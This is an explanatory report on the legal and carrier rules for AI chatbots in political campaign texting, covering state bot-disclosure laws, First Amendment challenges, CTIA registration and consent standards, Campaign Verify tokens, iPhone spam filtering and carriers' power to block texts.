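Other states' laws tend not to cover campaign texting bots, because their chatbot rules are limited to commerce and their election rules to certain media. Utah's chatbot rule covers suppliers who use generative AI with a consumer in connection with a transaction, according to MultiState's *States Have AI Chatbots in Their Crosshairs*, so it would not apply to a bot asking for votes. Maine's chatbot law is limited to trade and commerce. Maine also has a law on AI in campaign messages, but the Maine Legislature confined it to images, audio and video. Vermont's new election law concerns synthetic media showing speech or conduct that never occurred, according to State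 and Federal Communications (2026).

Legislators have generally treated chatbots as a consumer problem and AI in elections as a problem of fake pictures and voices, so a bot that types political arguments fits neither category.

### Congress and the federal challenge to state AI laws

One House bill, the Quashing Unwanted and Interruptive Electronic Telecommunications Act (QUIET Act), would require callers to disclose when a robocall uses AI to emulate a human, and would raise fines for some TCPA violations. Another, the Creating Legal and Ethical AI Recordings Act, would give the FCC a statutory basis for applying its standards for artificial and prerecorded messages to messages generated by AI. The Congressional Research Service listed both as pending in May 2026, and neither appears to have passed since. Both will expire if Congress doesn't pass them by early January 2027.

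Even if the QUIET Act passed, it might mostly affect bots that speak, not bots that text. The Congressional Research Service uses "robocall" to include autodialed texts. If the bill also covers only texts that are autodialed, it would apply to few campaign texts, because few campaign platforms have counted as autodialers since *Duguid*.

A third bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Conversational AI Services Act* (2026), would require chatbot operators to tell minors with accounts that they are interacting with AI. It would rarely apply to campaign texts, because hardly any voters are minors and people don't open an account to answer a campaign's text.

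The Trump administration has tried to limit state AI laws. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* describes an executive order challenging them. An executive order can direct federal agencies to oppose state laws, but only an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling can override one.

The main fight was over Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which concerned automated decisions about people such as employees and borrowers. Elon Musk sued and the Justice Department intervened, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act*. A court paused enforcement only because the state was going to replace the law, and it didn't rule on the merits, according to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026). The state then passed a narrower law, and the case left no precedent that a campaign could use against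 a bot disclosure law.

None of this appears to have changed the laws in New Jersey, North Dakota or California, and it would be foolish for a campaign to risk ignoring them because of the executive order. But the Colorado case shows that federal pressure can work without a court ruling, because a state may weaken its own law to end a lawsuit.

### How voters respond to a bot that identifies itself

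People in the texting business disagree about whether disclosure makes bot texts less effective. Josh Justice of Peerly thinks campaigns should say immediately that a bot is texting. He also told Javaid that a disclaimer "defeats the purpose of what everybody started out doing," presumably because a personal text works by seeming to come from a person.

Convos, however, encourages campaigns to disclose the bot in the first text. Andrew Missey, who founded the company with Tom Carroll, told Campaigns & Elections that some recipients are reluctant to talk to an AI, but others ask more questions and have longer conversations when they know they are texting one. He called this evidence anecdotal, and he has an obvious interest in believing it. It is still plausible, since people may be more willing to ask software a basic or embarrassing question than to ask a stranger.

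Defend Our Courts disclosed that it was using a bot and got few replies. The disclosure may not have been the cause, because the group was texting undecided voters who had probably never heard of it.

The example campaign could test at little expense whether mentioning the AI changes the reply rate. It could send half its list, chosen at random, an opening text that mentions the AI and send the other half the same text without the mention. With 50,000 people in each group and a reply rate near 7%, a difference of about a third of a percentage point would be larger than chance usually produces. The test should leave out New Jersey voters to avoid breaking that state's law.

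Reply rates wouldn't show whether voters trusted or believed the bot, since some people may reply only to goad it. To measure persuasion, the campaign would have to poll both groups afterward, including the people who never replied.

### The argument for requiring disclosure

When New Jersey was considering its first bot law, a supporter quoted by the New Jersey Assembly Democrats said people have a right to know whether they're dealing with "an actual person or a computer." Chris Tully, who chairs the committee that approved the 2026 bills, told News 12 New Jersey that residents need protection from being "duped or deceived."

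A skeptic could answer that a true statement about Smith's school policy is just as true whether a person or a bot writes it. Campaigns have long used speechwriters and scripts without saying so. On this view, voters need protection from false statements, which other laws can address, and it doesn't matter who writes the message.

When a volunteer spends an evening answering voters' questions, the voters learn that at least one neighbor cares enough about a candidate to do it. A bot that doesn't identify itself can give thousands of voters the same impression even if the candidate has no supporters. Disclosure also helps voters judge how far to rely on an answer. Someone who knows that a bot supplied the address of a polling place has a reason to check it with the election office.

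Voters who mistake a bot for a sympathetic volunteer might also tell it about a sick child or a lost job, details they might hesitate to type into a campaign's database. This is probably the best reason to require disclosure at the start of a conversation rather than only when the voter asks.

### The free speech objection

The First Amendment protects the right to choose what not to say in political speech. When New Jersey's first bot bill appeared, the constitutional scholar Toni Massaro told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2018) that it was a thoughtful effort to address a significant problem, but that "it has legal perils." The newspaper also asked whether disclosure could lead to a loss of anonymity online.

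The Supreme Court has ruled both ways on whether political speakers can be required to identify themselves. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), it struck down a ban on anonymous campaign leaflets. In *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), it upheld a requirement that political ads identify who is responsible for them.

A bot disclosure rule requires less than either of those laws did, because senders can reveal that a bot is writing without identifying themselves. The risk to anonymity comes from enforcement. If the state suspects that an unsigned social media account is a bot, its owner may have to come forward to prove otherwise. That is a serious worry for a private critic of the government, but much less so for a campaign that names its candidate in the text.

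A federal court blocked a California law against materially deceptive AI election content in October 2024 on First Amendment grounds, and Minnesota's law faces a similar challenge, according to WashU Law's *Political Media*. In 2026 a federal court in Hawaii held the state's law on deceptive election media unconstitutional. These laws regulate deceptive media, so enforcing them can require officials or judges to decide what is deceptive. The ACLU of Rhode Island raised that objection to a 2024 state bill, warning that politicians could use it to deter protected speech.

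New Jersey's bot law avoids that problem because it lets a campaign say anything, true or false, as long as it adds a short, accurate disclosure about the bot. A court would still ask whether the state has a good enough reason to compel the disclosure, but the state would have a much better chance than California or Hawaii had. California's bot law may be safer still because it applies only to deliberate deception. It therefore doesn't cover a bot that voters mistake for a person when no one intended to deceive them.

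North Dakota's fixed disclaimer is more open to challenge. If Smith wrote every word of a message and used AI only to reproduce her voice, the disclaimer "this content generated by artificial intelligence" would mislead listeners about who chose the words. The state would struggle to explain why she couldn't say, more accurately, that the voice was synthetic.

The ban in S3702 and A4741, as LegiPlex summarizes it, would be the hardest to defend. It would block truthful, clearly labeled answers to voters during the three months when they are most likely to ask questions. New Jersey could get most of the benefit by requiring a label, and courts usually expect a state to try the less restrictive method before it forbids political speech.

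## What phone carriers require of campaigns

Phone carriers set their own conditions for mass texting, so they can refuse to deliver a campaign's texts even if it follows the TCPA. During the 2026 midterms, they required political committees to prove their identity, and texting companies turned away committees that hadn't. Carriers also expected every recipient to have opted in. The example campaign could prove its identity but couldn't meet the opt-in condition, because it took its 100,000 numbers from a voter file. Many real campaigns were in the same position, and carriers seem to have mostly tolerated it.

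### Who counts as a mass texter

Businesses and campaigns send bulk texts from ordinary ten-digit numbers through a service called 10DLC ("ten-digit long code"). The main standard for it is *Messaging Principles and Best Practices* (2023) from CTIA, the wireless industry's trade association. Lawyers and texting platforms were still citing this edition in 2026.

CTIA calls its principles voluntary. But carriers require bulk senders to follow them, according to *Beyond TCPA Compliance*, a guide from the law firm Holland & Knight (Ricci, 2026). A sender that doesn't comply may have its registration rejected, which can delay it by weeks, or get a lower "trust score" that makes its texts less likely to arrive.

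CTIA classifies texts by who sends them, whereas a campaign's duties under the TCPA depend heavily on its equipment. A political campaign is a "Non-Consumer" even if it texts slowly and holds real conversations, and so is anyone who texts on its behalf, including a volunteer. The manual click that P2P platforms rely on in autodialer disputes therefore doesn't affect how CTIA classifies their texts. Twilio, whose software many texting services use, also treats everything it transmits as bulk traffic, "regardless of the actual content of the message."

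### Verification and registration

A political committee starts by proving its identity. Carriers were reluctant to judge which political messages were legitimate (Social Science Research Council, 2020), so a nonprofit called Campaign Verify took on the narrower job of checking who sent them.

Bandwidth, a company that connects senders to the carriers, describes the process in its guide *Campaign Verify tokens for political messaging*. Campaign Verify looks up the committee's filing with the Federal Election Commission or a state or local election authority, then sends a PIN by text, email, phone or mail. Once the committee confirms the PIN, it gets a code called an authorization token. This costs $95, and Campaign Verify usually decides within two business days. A mailed PIN takes another five to ten, so a committee that chose mail in late October could have missed the election.

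Carriers have required the Campaign Verify token for political texts from ten-digit numbers since 2021. On February 17, 2026, they extended the requirement to toll-free numbers and to short codes, the five- and six-digit numbers that large senders use. Committees already texting from toll-free numbers also had to add a token, according to Twilio's *Campaign Verify Token Requirement for Toll-Free Messaging Political Traffic* (2026). Current tokens expire on January 31, 2027.

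Next, the committee's texting vendor registers it with The Campaign Registry, a database that the major carriers created in 2020. In this registry, a "campaign" is a messaging program, such as a series of fundraising texts, and not a run for office. The vendor describes who is texting, what they will send and how, and carriers use those details to check the program, according to Faegre Drinker (2025). Ricci adds that reviewers may also examine sample messages, the sender's privacy policy and how recipients give consent. Samples can only suggest what a campaign's texting bot might send, because the bot writes each answer afresh. i360's *Steps for Text Registration* (2026), written for users of a political data platform, puts the whole process at about three business days if the committee submits everything correctly.

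A committee that uses several vendors may need several tokens, because The Campaign Registry ties each token to a single registered "brand," its term for a sender's entry in the database. The example campaign might move its bot to a separate company to protect its opening texts from an autodialer claim. If that company registered the campaign again, the campaign would need another token.

T-Mobile doesn't cap how many texts verified committees can send in a day, according to *Campaign Verification*, a guide from the organizing platform Solidarity Tech. Section 501(c)(4) nonprofits, a common form for advocacy groups that get involved in elections, can't use Campaign Verify, so they presumably register as ordinary senders with ordinary limits.

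A token shows that Jane Smith's committee really is Jane Smith's committee. It shows nothing about whether voters want to hear from her.

### The opt-in standard

CTIA expects senders to get consent even when the law doesn't require it, which is the largest difference between its standard and the law. The example campaign has no consent for its 100,000 opening texts. Federal law probably doesn't require it, but CTIA's standard does for all of them.

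The form of consent depends on the message. For informational texts, CTIA asks for express permission, which can be spoken. It asks for written permission for promotional texts, which it describes as prompting people to "buy something, go somewhere, or otherwise take action." Voting is an action, so an appeal for votes could need the written permission that federal law requires only for sales messages. A campaign could argue that its appeal isn't promotional, because CTIA also defines a promotional message as one containing "a sales or marketing promotion." Phone numbers taken from a voter file come with neither spoken nor written permission, so they don't meet CTIA's standard for either type of message.

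CTIA tells senders not to use rented, sold or shared opt-in lists, even though the FCC accepts that an intermediary can sometimes pass on a person's consent. If Smith lends her volunteer list to a Senate candidate, the candidate breaks this rule by using it, and Smith may contradict her own privacy policy. According to Ricci, the standard requires the policy to say that the sender doesn't share or sell mobile information.

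CTIA treats the bot's answers more leniently if the voter starts the conversation. Someone who sees a number on a yard sign and texts a question has given implied consent to a relevant answer. The 7,000 voters in the example haven't given implied consent because the campaign texted them first. The campaign could still get consent during the conversation, since CTIA accepts permission given by text. If the bot asks "May we keep texting you about the election?" and the voter says yes, the campaign should save the exchange with the time and phone number.

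FCC rules and the industry's standard have more recently diverged on opt-outs. CTIA wants senders to let people opt out at any time, even if their consent was never required, and to send one confirmation and no further messages. It also tells senders to act on ordinary language such as "please opt me out," except where a particular word could unsubscribe someone by accident. Under the FCC's new opt-out rules, a campaign that accepts only STOP could lawfully keep texting a voter who wrote "please leave me alone," but it would breach CTIA's standard.

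Replying STOP should take a voter off one campaign's texting list, but it doesn't remove the number from the voter file that other campaigns and outside groups use. Drusch (2026) reported this from Texas two weeks before the election in *‘There’s no way to stop them’*.

### Rules for AI conversations

It isn't clear whether any carrier or registry had a rule specifically for AI-generated conversations by the election, but the general rules already covered them. CTIA's provisions on consent, opt-outs and content apply equally to replies written by people and by software, and CTIA expressly excludes campaign texting that is automated "in whole or in part" from normal consumer texting. The *2026 Guide to TCPA Compliance for SMS in the US*, from the texting platform Infobip, tells businesses to handle AI-written texts like "any other automated send," with the same consent and registration.

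Under this approach, a bot named Jen can meet the general consent and registration rules without disclosing that it is software. The industry seemed more interested in selling AI conversations than in restricting them. At a CTIA event in October 2025, companies discussed combining AI with RCS, a newer texting format, to create "personalized interactions," according to Wiley Connect's *ConnectMobile Delves Into AI-Enhanced Messaging, Scalable Innovation, Branded Calling ID™*.

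CTIA's content rules are a bigger risk for bots. Senders are supposed to monitor for and prevent misleading or defamatory messages. A chatbot that invented a polling place or falsely accused Smith's opponent of a crime would put the campaign in breach.

### How far carriers enforce the standard

Carriers and their partners enforce the identity requirement strictly. Bandwidth won't carry a political committee's bulk texts without a token. Twilio's *30501*, which explains one of its error codes, says the company blocks all traffic to the United States and Canada from a toll-free number until the number passes verification.

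Carriers appear not to have enforced the opt-in requirement, which would have stopped much of the political texting in 2026. *Political texts are surging in 2026* (Mesmer, 2026) put the number of political texts in the "tens of billions" by early October. That total doesn't separate texts people signed up for from texts they didn't, but Drusch found that both parties rely on purchased phone numbers. CBS News' *Political texts and calls flood Michigan voters' phones as Election Day approaches* described the resulting volume of messages in late October.

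Switchboard's *iOS 26 Announcement*, a 2025 notice to the texting platform's political clients, said that carriers don't generally consider political traffic spam. T-Mobile's code of conduct says its bulk network isn't for "unconsented messaging," yet the company gives verified committees unlimited daily volume. In the summer of 2026, Scale to Win's *Industry Standards*, which lists the codes its contracts refer to, still named T-Mobile's November 2020 code and AT&T's June 2020 code. A campaign that uses such a platform to text people who haven't consented risks breaching its contract, but carriers have shown little interest in such breaches.

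Carriers can impose penalties. In January 2024, T-Mobile began fining companies for bulk texts that break its code. PolitiFact reported that the fines apply to messaging vendors, not to people texting their friends. A vendor could try to recover a fine from the campaign that caused it.

Carriers' automated filters may also reject a campaign's texts because a scammer used the same number earlier, according to *The Spam Folder Is Coming for Political Texts* (2026), a column by Caitlin Huxley in Campaigns & Elections. Huxley recommends asking vendors about STIR/SHAKEN, a system that confirms a caller isn't faking a number. This is good advice for phone calls, but it doesn't help with texts. The FCC has declined to require authentication for texts because the technology needed more study, according to the Congressional Research Service.

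### Filters on the voter's phone

Texts that the carrier delivers may still land in a folder the voter rarely opens. Android phones have sorted some texts into spam folders for years. In September 2025, Apple released iOS 26, which made it easier to screen texts from unknown numbers.

According to Apple's *View conversations from unknown senders in Messages on your iPhone*, the setting that screens texts from unknown senders is off by default, except for people who had already turned on its predecessor. The National Republican Senatorial Committee was therefore wrong about the default when it warned, in a memo reported by 9to5Mac, that political texts would go silently to an "Unknown" inbox "by default."

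If a voter does turn the filter on, one reply to an unknown sender doesn't move the conversation to the main list. A voter who asks a bot about schools and puts the phone away may therefore get no alert when it answers 30 seconds later. The filter stops applying after the voter has replied three times, which gives campaigns a reason to prolong the conversation. By Vector Political's figures, perhaps 700 to 1,400 of the example campaign's 7,000 respondents would reply that many times.

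CampaignHQ, a Republican phone vendor, found after six months that reply and opt-out rates for its text programs matched those from before iOS 26, according to Campaigns & Elections' *What iOS 26 Actually Means for Campaign Calls and Texts*. The company's founder, who sells voter contact, wrote the article and gave no rates for texts. Replies could also hold steady while fewer people saw the messages, because the people most likely to turn on a filter are those who never answered political texts. The six months ended around March 2026, well before the fall surge in campaign texts.

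Some campaigns looked for ways around the filter. WinRed, the Republican fundraising platform, began offering donors a contact card, according to Campaigns & Elections' *iOS 26 is Out Next Week. Here's What Campaigners Should Know*. If a donor saves the card, the phone no longer treats the campaign as an unknown sender.

Apple's filter for unknown senders gives no special treatment to campaigns that the carriers have verified. In *Texting Vendor Wonder Cave Aims To Reduce Friction From iOS 26*, a sponsored interview in Campaigns & Elections, a Wonder Cave executive complained that Apple wouldn't explain why it ignored the existing checks. But a voter who turns on the filter probably wants to screen verified strangers too.

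### The dispute over carriers' power to block

Carriers have wide discretion over texts. In 2018 the FCC classified text messaging as an information service, which freed carriers from the common-carrier duties that apply to ordinary phone calls. A campaign whose texts aren't delivered can ask its vendor to find out why, but it has no general right to an explanation or an appeal.

Responsible Enterprises Against Consumer Harassment (R.E.A.C.H.), a business group, has petitioned the FCC to limit or ban carriers' blocking and mislabeling. Its supporters complain about text blocking and registration as well as about calls, according to the National Law Review. *ANOTHER CRITICAL COMMENT* (2026), a post on TCPAWorld, a blog that promotes the group's work, says carriers "label first and ask questions later" and argues that call centers have to use large banks of phone numbers to get around illegal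 blocking. Carriers could reply that spammers also switch numbers to get around blocking, and CTIA tells text senders not to spread messages across many numbers.

Political consultants want an exemption. In its principles for lawmakers, AAPC (2025) argues that rules against commercial spam can chill protected political speech. That argument has weight against a government rule but much less against a carrier's own terms, because the First Amendment doesn't restrict private companies.

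Consumer groups think carriers should do more. The National Consumer Law Center (2024) told the FCC that those who want to undo the CTIA protections "simply want to send more texts," and that one of them represented telemarketers and lead generators. In February 2026, the group's *Reply Comments* (2026) on the FCC's own rules urged the agency to encourage easy, automated opt-outs. Voters also seem to support requiring consent. In research by CTIA, which was defending its own standard, 90% of Democrats and 85% of Republicans said campaigns should have to get consent before texting, a margin too large to dismiss.

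The businesses have a stronger argument about procedure than about consent. When nearly every campaign that texts from a voter file breaches the opt-in standard, a carrier has a valid reason to block almost any of them. Nothing suggests that carriers used this power to favor a party in 2026. Requiring carriers to give reasons and hear appeals promptly would make such favoritism harder without forcing them to deliver spam.

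As of mid-May 2026, the FCC hadn't asked for public comment on the R.E.A.C.H. petition. TCPAWorld noted at the time that the petition wasn't among the 11 older filings the agency had dismissed. In June, R.E.A.C.H. (2026) was still urging the FCC to act on it. The agency has shown little sign of supporting the petition. In September, the FCC's *CONSUMER AND GOVERNMENTAL AFFAIRS BUREAU SEEKS COMMENT ON ROBOCALL SCORECARD* (2026) listed call blocking and call labeling among the agency's tools against illegal robocalls.
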